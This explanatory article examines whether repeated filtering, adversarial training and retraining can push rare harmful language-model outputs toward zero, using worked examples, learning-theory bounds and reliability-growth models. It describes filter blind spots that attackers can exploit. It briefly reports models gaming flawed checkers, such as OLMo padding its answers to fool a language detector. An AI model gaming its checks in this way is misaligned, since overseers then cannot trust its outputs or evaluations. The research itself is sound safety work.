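# Can repeated feedback and filtering push rare harmful AI outputs toward zero?

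## How the loop works and what "near zero" can mean

Developers often pair a language model, the generator, with a second model, the filter. The filter is a classifier that scores each of the generator's outputs for harmfulness and blocks those with high scores before they reach the public. Filters make mistakes, so a few harmful outputs still get through. A developer can collect these failures, retrain the filter on them, generate again through the new filter and repeat. When people or programs search for the failures on purpose, researchers call the procedure adversarial training. How far this loop can reduce the rate of harmful outputs matters most for systems that answer an enormous number of requests or in which a single harmful output could do great damage.

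### One round of the loop

Suppose a chat service answers questions about cleaning. Bleach mixed with vinegar gives off chlorine gas, so the developer counts any answer that recommends the mixture as harmful. A user asks how to whiten a bathtub, and the generator drafts an answer that recommends it. The filter scores the draft 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It blocks any output that scores above a threshold, which the developer has set at 0.5, so the user never sees the draft. The service then resamples, meaning it draws another output from the generator for the same question. Generators choose their words partly at random, so the new draft usually differs. This one recommends baking soda and scores 0.02, so the service sends it to the user.

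The filter can make two kinds of error. A draft that suggests adding a splash of vinegar to the bleach "for shine" might score 0.1 and reach the user. That is a false negative, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful outputs that the filter lets through. A draft that warns against mixing the two might score 0.9 because it contains the same words. Blocking it is a false positive, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that the filter blocks. Blocking or declining too many harmless requests is called over-refusal. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful drafts but also more harmless ones.

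After the service has run for a while, the developer looks for harmful answers that got past the filter. A person or another model labels which answers are harmful. The developer adds these labels to the training data, retrains the filter and runs the generator with it again, which completes one round.

Failures that share a cause form a failure mode. For example, the filter might miss answers that use a brand name instead of the word "bleach". One batch of labelled examples may fix them all. Until then, those answers are also a blind spot, meaning the filter passes them every time, however often the service resamples. A user who notices the gap and words a request so that the answer will contain only brand names has made an adversarial example, an input or output designed to make the filter misjudge it.

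Reviewing random outputs wastes most of the reviewers' time because nearly all outputs are harmless. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, described a more efficient method used at an AI safety lab, which is to label outputs that barely passed the filter. If a filter accepts anything it rates at least 99% likely to be safe, and its ratings are accurate, then an output rated 99.1% is nine times as likely to be harmful as one rated 99.9%. Shlegeris also pointed out that any method that is good at finding the filter's mistakes could be added to the deployed filter to stop them. Such a method is therefore partly an improvement to the filter itself, although running it on every output may take too many resources.

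### What one pass leaves behind

Let p be the share of candidates that are harmful before filtering. A fraction p·FNR of all candidates is harmful and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − FPR) is harmless and passes. The residual rate, the share of released outputs that are still harmful, is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

residual rate = p·FNR / (p·FNR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR))

Suppose that p is 1%, the FNR is 5% and the FPR is 2%. Of 100,000 candidates, 1,000 are harmful, and the filter passes 50 of them. It also passes 97,020 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The public receives 97,070 outputs, of which about 0.05%, or one in 1,940, are harmful. The filter has cut the rate roughly twentyfold, almost entirely because of its low FNR. Raising the FPR from 2% to 50% would only double the residual rate, though it would block half of the harmless answers.

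Drawing more candidates does not improve on this figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for systems that generate several candidates and submit one that a checker accepts. Applied to a harm filter, it gives the chance of releasing a harmless output within N draws as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the share of candidates that are harmless and pass, and s is the share that pass at all. Extra draws shrink the chance that the user gets no answer, in the example from 2.9% with one draw to under 0.1% with two. The ratio a/s does not contain N. Among the answers that do go out, the harmful share stays at 0.05% whether the service allows two draws or two thousand. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reached the same ceiling in their work on computer programs checked by incomplete tests, and no computing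 budget lifts it. (Both papers call a wrong answer that passes a false positive, because their checkers look for correct answers. For a filter that looks for harm, the same error is a false negative.)

Running a deterministic filter a second time removes nothing, because it gives the same text the same score every time. The 50 harmful outputs that passed once will pass again. If the filter's errors on the two passes were independent, only 5% of 5% of the harmful outputs would survive, and the residual rate would drop to about 0.003%. One of Iyengar's propositions is that if a checker always gives the same verdict on a given candidate, a majority vote over any number of calls has exactly the error rates of a single call. Adding other checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data on a set of mathematics problems,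 a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

The worked example also assumes that all prompts are equally likely to produce harm. Suppose instead that the whole 1% comes from one prompt in 90, on which nine drafts out of ten are harmful. If the service resamples until something passes, the same formula with p = 90% makes 31% of the answers to those prompts harmful. Averaged over all prompts, the residual rate is then 0.35%, nearly seven times the earlier figure, even though the filter and the overall share of harmful drafts are the same. The rate is higher because the service keeps resampling on the prompts where it should stop. Shlegeris noted the same danger, writing that when a filter has rejected 99 drafts in a row and accepts the hundredth, the chance that the acceptance is a mistake may be unusually high. The filter can allow for this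 by becoming stricter with each rejection, and the service can also stop after a few draws and decline to answer.

### Repairing the filter or the generator

A developer can lower the FNR by retraining the filter, or lower p by retraining the generator on outputs that passed. The plan Shlegeris set out included both approaches. Redwood Research would first train a filter and resample any output it rejected, then train a single generator to behave like the filtered system, using the filter's score as the reward. Training the generator was meant to save compute, since a filtered system may have to run two models several times for each answer.

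Halving both p and the FNR cuts the residual rate to about a quarter, but only if the filter still catches the same share of the harmful drafts that the generator produces. Training on filtered outputs undermines that condition. If a generator learns to imitate the released outputs perfectly, its share of harmful drafts might drop from 1% to 0.05%, but all the remaining harmful drafts are of a kind that the old filter passes. The filter's FNR on this new generator is therefore 100%, and the residual rate is still 0.05%. The developer no longer needs to resample, but the released outputs are no safer than before.

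Lowering the rate further requires information from outside the filter, which in practice means labels from a judge who can recognise what the filter misses. Stroebl and colleagues raised a related worry that training on answers approved by an imperfect checker lets mislabelled examples into the data and may teach the model to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

### Three rates that "near zero" may describe

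The most familiar target is the average rate of harmful outputs on ordinary traffic, meaning requests from normal use rather than deliberate attacks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured this rate for several OpenAI models on ChatGPT conversations, using another model as the judge. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses. On hard prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, the rate was 21%, more than 300 times as high.

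The failure rate on hard prompts is not simply a scaled-up version of the rate in ordinary traffic. For extremist content, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard set but 4.6 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic, while the rate on hard prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. A developer who tracked only the hard prompts would have thought the problem was shrinking. Measuring ordinary traffic also has a limit, because very rare failures seldom appear in a sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) put that limit at about one in 200,000 messages for these experiments.

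A developer may care instead about the rate on the worst single prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one output sampled for that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. The "worst-query risk" is the largest such probability among n prompts. The paper also defines "behavior frequency", the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen level, and "aggregate risk", the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts receives one answer. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

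Two systems can have the same average rate of harm but very different worst-query risks. Suppose that in the first system, one prompt in a million produces harm half the time and the rest never do, while in the second, every prompt has a one-in-two-million chance of producing harm. Both average one harmful output per two million queries. Their aggregate risks are also similar: if each of the million prompts is sent once, the chance of at least one harmful output is 50% in the first system and 39% in the second. But the worst-query risk is 50% in the first and one in two million in the second. Anyone who finds the bad prompt in the first system can send it ten times and will almost certainly get a harmful output, whereas the second system has no such prompt.

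Under deliberate attack, the failure rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. An attacker who fails with one prompt can try another, so there is no fixed set of requests to average over. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed two substitutes: the failure rate on examples that adversaries have already written, and the difficulty of finding a new one with a given style of attack. The second can be measured in minutes. That time can double while the failure rate on ordinary traffic stays the same, and someone with better tools may shorten it again without any change to the system.

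### Why tiny rates matter, and where the aim came from

A failure rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures in a billion outputs. The filter in the worked example, with a residual rate of about 0.05%, would let through about 515,000. To expect fewer than one, the developer would have to cut that rate by a further factor of more than 500,000. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. If one output in 100,000 were a failure, a test sample of 1,000 outputs would contain no failures 99 times out of 100.

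Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable depends on how harmful each one is. Ten thousand answers that help someone make a poison are far worse than ten thousand rude ones. The goal of almost zero failures comes from people concerned with the more serious kind. Ziegler and colleagues called their setting high-stakes reliability, in which a system must perform well on its intended task without a single catastrophic failure in deployment. They assume that careful review can recognise a catastrophe safely during training but may be impractical for every deployed output. For instance, people might be able to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. The filter approximates the reviewers' judgment at that scale. Their test case was a story generator that should never add an injury, and Redwood Research later acknowledged that it fell short of that goal.

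The underlying model dates back to *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), which imagined a learner with access to an oracle that can tell whether any record of behaviour is catastrophic. The learner can consult the oracle in training but not in deployment, where there is no time to wait for a verdict. Before each deployment, the developer searches all possible situations for catastrophes, adds any found to the training data with a penalty, and searches again. Christiano noted that this process provably converges if the learner is competent and some policy exists that never causes a catastrophe. Because the search grows exponentially, Christiano suggested replacing it with a second model trained to provoke failures, hoping that if this adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, real situations will not either. Christiano added that the approach has serious problems and probably cannot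 work on its own.

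## What learning theory proves about repeated filtering

Christiano argued that the loop converges but did not estimate how many outputs a judge would have to inspect. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) derived a figure in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*. They modelled a generator as a probability distribution over outputs and gave the developer an oracle that correctly labels any single output as valid or invalid. Their examples of invalid outputs were nonsense, such as formulas that fail to compile, but the mathematics does not depend on why an output is unacceptable, so "invalid" can also mean "harmful".

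### The loop as an algorithm

The developer starts with a sample of good outputs to imitate and a fixed set Q of possible generators, called a model class. The finished generator should cover the good outputs well and almost never produce harmful ones. Hanneke and colleagues measured coverage with a loss, a penalty between 0 and M that rises as the generator gives good outputs less probability. The developer sets two tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂. The loss may exceed that of the best completely harmless generator in Q by at most ε₁, and the harmful share of outputs may be at most ε₂.

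Each round then has four steps:

1. Consider only the generators in Q that can never produce an output on the list of known harmful ones, and choose the one with the lowest loss.
2. Draw a batch of T outputs from it.
3. Ask the oracle about each output in the batch.
4. If none is harmful, stop and use this generator. Otherwise, add the harmful outputs to the list and start again.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that this procedure, with one further step for cases in which it does not stop, meets both tolerances with a probability of 3/4. Running it several times and keeping the best result brings that probability as close to 1 as the developer likes. The number of queries to the oracle is on the order of

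M² log|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂)

where |Q| is the number of generators in the class. Making the harmful share ten times smaller takes ten times as many queries, while squaring the number of generators only doubles the bill.

The procedure needs the further step because Q can contain a vast number of generators, each with its own harmful outputs, and removing them one at a time could take impractically long. The algorithm therefore stops after R rounds, where R is on the order of M/ε₁. It picks one of the R generators at random and draws outputs from it, but releases an output only if some generator from a later round could also have produced it. Otherwise it releases a fixed output known to be harmless, which in a chat service could be a polite refusal.

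To see why this removes nearly all the harm, suppose the random pick is the generator from round 5. Consider any other generator in Q that could produce some of the same harmful outputs, and suppose these shared outputs make up at least a fraction ε₂/R of everything the round-5 generator produces. The batch size T is large enough that the round-5 batch almost certainly included one of them. The oracle flagged that output and it went onto the list, so the algorithm could never choose the other generator afterwards. Each generator from a later round therefore lets through less than ε₂/R of harmful material. There are fewer than R of these generators, so together they let through less than ε₂.

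The process removes few good outputs. The final step blocks a good output only if the algorithm happened to pick the last round whose generator could produce it. Each output has at most one such round, so the chance of picking it is at most one in R.

### The price of staying inside the model class

The finished system is an early generator filtered by the later ones, and it usually does not belong to Q. Hanneke and colleagues use a "needle in a haystack" example to show how much allowing systems outside Q can reduce the number of queries. Every generator in Q outputs the number 0 half the time and one other number, different for each generator, the rest of the time. The good data consist entirely of zeros. Only one of the other numbers is harmless, and the developer does not know which. A developer who must deploy a generator from Q has to find that number, and each query rules out only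 one candidate. With a million numbers, this takes about 500,000 queries on average. If the developer may add a filter, they can block everything except 0 without making any queries.

A second construction requires exponentially many queries. Each output is a setting of d switches, and each generator holds some switches fixed and sets the rest at random. A hidden set contains a third of the switches. An output is harmful if it turns on at least a sixth of all the switches, including at least one outside the hidden set. The good data always have exactly one switch on, so they reveal nothing about the hidden set. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a list of e^(d/216) possible hidden sets and showed that each query eliminates at most one. With 10,000 switches, the list has more than 10²⁰ entries. A developer who wants nearly the best possible coverage has to search this list even to reduce the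 harmful share to a quarter.

This bears on Redwood Research's plan to train a single generator that behaves like the filtered system. If that generator must come from a class as restricted as the original class, finding a clean one may take an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case, even when the filtered system takes little computation to build. A richer class might contain a good imitation, but the theorem does not cover how much computation it would take to train.

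### What the guarantee takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the oracle labels every output correctly. The tolerance ε₂ applies to harm as the oracle labels it. Suppose the developer aims for one harmful output in 100,000, but the oracle always labels as harmless a kind of harm that appears in ten of every 100,000 outputs. The algorithm never lists those outputs, so the true rate may be eleven in 100,000 however many queries the developer makes. If the oracle instead labels a harmless output as harmful, the algorithm lists it and rules out every generator that can produce it, possibly including the best one.

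Step 1 requires a generator that gives listed outputs a probability of exactly zero. Language models ordinarily give every text a nonzero probability, so no setting of their parameters would meet this requirement. The final step would also fail, because every later model could in principle have produced every output. A developer could treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero, but would then have to find the best model under that constraint, and the theorem assumes a subroutine that can do this.

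Q must also contain at least one generator that never causes harm. Hanneke and colleagues gave a second algorithm for when the best usable generator has a harmful share α. It reaches a harmful share of α + ε₂, but its query count grows with 1/ε₂³, so making ε₂ ten times smaller requires about a thousand times as many queries. They did not find an efficient way to run it.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound on the number of queries is impractically large. A generator with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, which makes log|Q| about 11 billion. With M/ε₁ at 10 and a target of one in 100,000, the formula gives roughly 10¹⁷ queries before any constant factor. That many queries are enough in the worst case. A real developer might need far fewer, but the theorem can't be used to work out how many. The guarantee also applies only to the average over outputs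 that the generator itself produces. Requests of a new kind, or from an attacker, change that distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Cheaper guarantees when harm has a simple boundary

Hanneke and colleagues assumed nothing about what harmful outputs have in common. In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) asked how much it helps a developer to know that the line between harmful and harmless outputs is not too complicated. They measured complexity by the VC dimension of a class of filters, which is the size of the largest set of outputs that the filters can label in every possible combination of harmful and harmless.

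Filters that use the same harmfulness score and differ only in their threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single output both ways, because some thresholds block it and others pass it. But they can't label two outputs with different scores in all four possible ways, because no threshold blocks the lower-scoring output and passes the higher-scoring one. Filters that block everything between two scores have a VC dimension of 2. More flexible classes of filters have higher VC dimensions, and finding the right filter in them takes more examples.

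Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm first fits a generator to the good data without regard to harm. It then draws outputs from that generator, has the oracle label them, and finds a filter that classifies these outputs and the good data correctly. The finished system releases only what the filter accepts. If the VC dimension is D, this takes about D/ε₂ queries, times a logarithmic factor. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the model class or the tolerance ε₁. For D = 1,000 and a target ε₂ of one in 100,000, D/ε₂ is 100 million.

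The saving over the earlier bound can be large, and the algorithm needs only one round if the batch of labels is big enough. More rounds could still help by directing labels to where they are most informative. Rittler and Chaudhuri pointed to results on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Under favourable conditions, the number of labels needed falls to about D·θ·log(1/ε₂), where θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how much of the data the remaining candidate filters disagree about. If θ were 2, the 100 million labels in the example would fall to about 23,000. But θ can be as large as 1/ε₂, which removes the saving. Redwood informally relied on θ being small when it labelled outputs that barely passed.

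The guarantee assumes that the class contains a filter that classifies every output correctly. Otherwise, the error rate has a minimum that more labels cannot lower. For neural networks, the VC dimension also grows with the number of parameters, so a filter flexible enough to satisfy the assumption may have a very large D. The generator must also already produce a reasonable fraction of harmless outputs. If only one draft in a hundred is harmless, blocking the other 99 makes any missed harm about a hundred times as large a share of the remaining outputs, and the number of queries rises accordingly.

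Rittler and Chaudhuri also studied a developer who relies on clean training data alone and never queries the oracle. If the model class contains the true distribution of the good data, fitting the generator closely enough is sufficient, because a generator that matches harmless data is harmless. They proved that with 1/(8ε₂) clean examples or fewer, any learner that must choose from the model class will, on some problem, miss the target with probability at least one in four. That limit is 12,500 examples for a target of one harmful output in 100,000, and 125 million for one in a billion. A generator that strays from the good data once in a billion outputs is almost identical to one that never strays, so a smaller sample cannot reliably distinguish them.

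### Few mistakes in total, but possibly a late one

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, bounded the total number of bad outputs a learner produces over its lifetime instead of their rate. Their learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which correctly defines the valid outputs. At each step it produces an output and then sees a new valid example, but it gets no feedback on whether its own output was valid.

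The learner gives each rule a weight and produces the output for which the rules permitting it have the greatest total weight. When an example breaks a rule, that rule's weight drops to zero. When a rule permits the example but forbids the output the learner just produced, its weight doubles. Every mistake therefore doubles the weight of the true rule, while the total weight of all rules never exceeds its starting value. With N rules of equal starting weight, the learner can make at most log₂ N mistakes, so it makes at most 19 with a million rules.

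The last of these mistakes can come arbitrarily late. Suppose there are only two possible rules, and they agree on a million outputs and nothing else. A learner can give those shared outputs for a million steps without error. Once all of them have appeared as examples, the learner has to guess which rule is true and may guess wrong. This late failure arises partly because the learner in this model is not allowed to repeat an example that has already appeared, whereas a chat service can repeat the same safe answer. Still, a service that keeps getting new questions may go a long time without an error only because it has not yet reached the questions on which the candidate rules differ.

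Kleinberg and colleagues showed that when the list of rules is infinite, a learner can keep its mistakes to about the logarithm of the true rule's position on the list, but only by giving up earlier guarantees about how soon the mistakes end.

### Retraining the generator on what passed

A developer without an oracle may retrain the generator on the outputs that pass a fixed, fallible filter. Let p₀(x) be the share of kind x among the original generator's outputs, and let a(x) be the probability that the filter passes an output of that kind. The share of kind x among the outputs that pass is proportional to p₀(x)·a(x). A generator trained to match those outputs produces each kind in the same proportion, and the next round of filtering multiplies by a(x) again. After t rounds, the share of kind x is proportional to p₀(x)·a(x)ᵗ.

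Suppose that 1% of the original outputs are harmful and that a hundredth of these, or 0.01% of all outputs, lie in a blind spot. The filter misses the other harmful outputs 5% of the time and has a false positive rate of 2%, so it passes 98% of the harmless ones. After t rounds,

residual rate = (0.0001 + 0.0099 × 0.05ᵗ) / (0.0001 + 0.0099 × 0.05ᵗ + 0.99 × 0.98ᵗ)

| Round | Blind-spot outputs per million released | Other harmful outputs per million released | Residual rate |
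|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 510 | 0.061% |
| 2 | 105 | 26 | 0.013% |
| 3 | 107 | 1 | 0.011% |
| 10 | 124 | 0 | 0.012% |
| 100 | 761 | 0 | 0.076% |

The first three rounds remove almost all the harmful outputs that the filter can detect. After that, the rate of harmful outputs rises slowly, because each round removes 2% of the harmless outputs and none of those in the blind spot. The blind spot's share therefore grows by about 2% a round, and after 228 rounds the harmful rate is back at the original 1%. A stricter threshold makes the rate rise faster. With a false positive rate of 20%, the blind spot's share would double about every three rounds.

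If the developer instead retrains the filter after round 3 on labeled blind-spot outputs, and the new filter misses only 5% of them, the rate falls to about 0.0006% in the next round.

The recursion assumes that the retrained generator writes new harmful and harmless outputs, and that the filter again misses 5% of the harmful ones. With the perfect imitation described earlier, the rate of harmful outputs would stay at 0.061%. A real generator may fall between these two cases, and the filter's miss rate is unlikely to stay at 5%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers in training, cites a checker whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generator grew stronger.

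Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score above average, follows a similar law. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that the outcome depends on the share of good outputs the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones. Bad outputs die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative, and its size affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its performance switched from improving to getting worse where the theory predicted.

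In the worked example, the filter accepts 98% of harmless outputs and about 6% of harmful ones, a difference of 92 percentage points. Rad and colleagues' rule would therefore predict that harmful outputs die out. But the filter accepts every harmful output in its blind spot, so the difference there is −2 percentage points. The prediction fails because the rule treats all harmful outputs as equally likely to pass.

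Such pockets exist in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks with tests that were too lenient but still better than chance on average. Before any training, three unrelated families of models produced the same wrong programs, and the tests accepted them. Rewards of this kind went to 8.82% of the programs written under the lenient tests, and nearly half of those programs were actually wrong. A single repair to the tests solved the problem for all three families, so fixing a blind spot found with one generator may help with others.

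Rad and colleagues also calculated how fast the bad share falls. With a perfect checker, it eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as many steps. If the checker sometimes rejects good outputs, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps.

### How curation narrows the generator

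The recursion is a special case of a process analysed by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example was image services such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures and let the user pick one to enlarge. If the next model trains on the chosen pictures, the users act as the filter. In the mathematical version, a curator sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a reward that represents the curator's preferences. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies every output's share by e^r(x), up to a common factor. Replacing e^r(x) with the filter's pass rate a(x) gives the recursion above.

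Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r(x) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The variance shrinks to zero, so progress slows as the outputs become more alike. In the limit, the generator produces only outputs with the highest reward it could reach at the start, in their original proportions. In the worked example, the blind spot has the highest pass rate, so the generator converges to producing only harmful outputs.

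That outcome depends on every harmless output having the same 2% chance of rejection. Suppose instead that half of the harmless outputs always pass and the other half pass 96% of the time. The overall false positive rate is still 2%, but the residual rate now levels off at 0.020%, because the harmless outputs that always pass survive filtering at the same rate as the harmful outputs in the blind spot. The outputs also become less varied, because the other half of the harmless ones, perhaps the answers that mention bleach to warn against it, gradually disappear.

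Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the narrowing with a generator of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator drifted towards producing only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still grew steadily more uneven, because its confidence was higher for some classes than for others.

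A checker's false alarms can similarly change how a model writes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. The model Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. Both models then improved at the task, but neither developers nor users would have wanted these changes in how they wrote.

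Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found a comparable limit for a model that learns a set of numbers instead of a mix of outputs. Their generator is a linear regression, and a checker accepts or rejects the generated data using its own slightly wrong estimate of the true coefficients. Retraining on the accepted data improves the generator's estimate at first by reducing random error, but over many rounds that estimate converges to the checker's, including its bias. A stricter checker makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value. The theorem assumes that a single true set of coefficients exists, and Yi and colleagues acknowledged that natural language may have no such "true model".

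### What fixed reference data change

Adding a fixed reference set to the filtered training data changes the limit of repeated filtering. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with enough reference data, the generator stays within a bounded distance of the reference distribution while its average reward still rises above the starting level. In their image experiment, training on a mixture with two-thirds real images kept the proportions of the ten classes roughly equal.

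*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the mixed process converges under certain conditions, which the earlier work did not prove. The proof covers curators who disagree with one another and choose somewhat at random, but not maliciously. When curators pick one of K outputs, the process converges to a single limit if the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for pairs and three-quarters for groups of four. Whether it always converges with less reference data remains an open question. For an unlimited number of candidates, the case that corresponds to the filter recursion, the paper gives an explicit limit under milder conditions.

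They also showed that without reference data, small changes in the reward can lead to completely different limits. In the worked example, blind-spot outputs start as one in 10,000 and always pass the filter, so the generator ends up entirely harmful. If they passed only 97% of the time, harmless outputs would have the advantage and the generator would slowly become entirely harmless. With reference data in the mixture, small changes in the reward produce only small changes in the result, at least under the conditions that Zhao and colleagues proved sufficient.

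The content of the reference data matters as much as the quantity. Suppose that reference data make up 10% of the training data in every round of the worked example. If they are unfiltered outputs of the original generator, the creep stops, but they keep reintroducing the harm that the filter removes. The residual rate therefore settles at 0.018%, above the 0.011% that the loop had reached in its third round. If the reference data are completely harmless, the blind spot's share shrinks by about 8% a round and tends to zero, even though the filter never catches a blind-spot output. Any share of harmless reference data above the filter's 2% false positive rate will drive the blind spot toward zero, because it dilutes the blind spot faster than the filter concentrates it.

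The second result in effect uses a perfect judge's labels, which enter through the training data. If whoever cleaned the reference set had the same blind spot as the filter, the share of the generator's outputs in that blind spot would settle at about 1.2 times the share in the reference set.

### Harm that no efficient filter can recognise

The query bounds above count labels but mostly leave out the computation needed to learn from them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that computation can be the obstacle, assuming time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates but have not unconditionally proved any of them secure.

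Under this assumption, for every language model there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish the two models' outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the generator and has trained on labelled examples of both kinds. Such a filter would pass harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, and further rounds of the loop would change nothing.

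The theorem establishes that such a model and measure of harm exist. Ball and colleagues constructed both for the purpose, and the proof doesn't estimate how often an ordinary language model would produce outputs like these. The theorem also doesn't apply to harm that a reader can easily recognise, such as a recommendation to mix bleach with vinegar. Ball and colleagues noted that an output filter is trivial to build for these cases. They were more concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain groups of clients.

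One defense of artificial constructions comes from the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that once looked contrived later led to real attacks. One example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This history is a good reason not to promise that filtering works for every possible model. Whether a particular filter will fail on a particular generator's outputs has to be measured, and the history gives no reason to expect failure.

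## Why each further reduction costs more

The bounds from learning theory describe the hardest problems a developer could face. Software engineers have long studied a simpler case, in which a program contains faults and programmers repair each one after it causes a failure. Their model predicts how the failure rate falls as testing continues, and it explains why the first rounds of the loop achieve much more than later ones.

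### Failure modes as a list of rates

Suppose that a system has N failure modes. Mode i accounts for a share λᵢ of released outputs, and the developer removes it completely the first time a judge sees it. The chance that t randomly chosen outputs all miss the mode is (1 − λᵢ)ᵗ, which is close to e^(−λᵢt) when λᵢ is small. A mode adds λᵢ to the residual rate if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. After t reviewed outputs, therefore,

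expected residual rate = λ₁e^(−λ₁t) + λ₂e^(−λ₂t) + … + λ_N e^(−λ_N t)

Suppose three modes occur at rates of one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million, making about 1% of outputs harmful. After 1,000 reviews, the expected rate is 0.0092%, about 110 times lower, because the reviewers have almost certainly found the most common mode. The next 1,000 reviews lower it only to 0.0083%, because after 2,000 reviews there is still an 82% chance that nobody has seen the second mode.

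### A bound that needs only the number of modes

A developer cannot know the rates of modes that nobody has seen. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that the number of modes is enough to give a worst-case bound. A common mode has probably gone by the time t outputs have passed review, and a very rare one adds little even if it survives. The most harmful rate lies in between. The derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t. A mode with that rate contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no mode can contribute more. With N modes, the expected residual rate is at most

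N/(e·t)

In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) proved the same bound for separate tests instead of continuous running time. The version for separate tests is the one that fits reviewed outputs.

With 1,000 modes and a million reviewed outputs, the bound is about 0.037%, or one harmful output in 2,700. To guarantee an expected rate of one in a million, the developer would have to review about 370 million.

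A system reaches the bound only when all its modes have a rate of exactly 1/t, which can happen at only one value of t. Bishop and Bloomfield also analysed a more favourable case, in which the rates span several orders of magnitude, with the same number of modes in each tenfold range. If 1,000 modes span five orders of magnitude, the expected rate after a million reviews is about 0.009%, roughly a quarter of the bound. Each tenfold increase in reviewing then uncovers about 200 more modes and cuts the rate tenfold.

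They compared the bound with records from real software. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault. A telephone switch with an estimated 175 faults was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the bound required, but its reliability dropped when new sites with different configurations came into service.

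The estimate of 175 was one and a half times the number of faults already known. Engineers can also estimate faults from the length of a program, but the number of failure modes in a language model is much harder to guess. If that number were unlimited, the bound would be useless. Bishop and Bloomfield noted that testing and repair would leave the failure rate unchanged if there were infinitely many, infinitely small faults.

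### How rare modes slow the decline

Two systems that start with the same rate of harm can respond very differently to review. In both systems in the table below, 1% of outputs are harmful at the start. The first system has 1,000 equally common modes. The second has infinitely many modes, with rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on relative to the most common one.

| Outputs reviewed | Residual rate, 1,000 equal modes | Residual rate, long tail of rare modes |
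|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.22% |
| 10,000 | 0.90% | 0.069% |
| 100,000 | 0.37% | 0.022% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0069% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.0022% |

The long-tailed system improves much faster at first because a few common modes cause most of its failures. After 10,000 reviews, each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes a hundred times as many reviews. Reaching a rate of one in a million would take almost five billion reviews.

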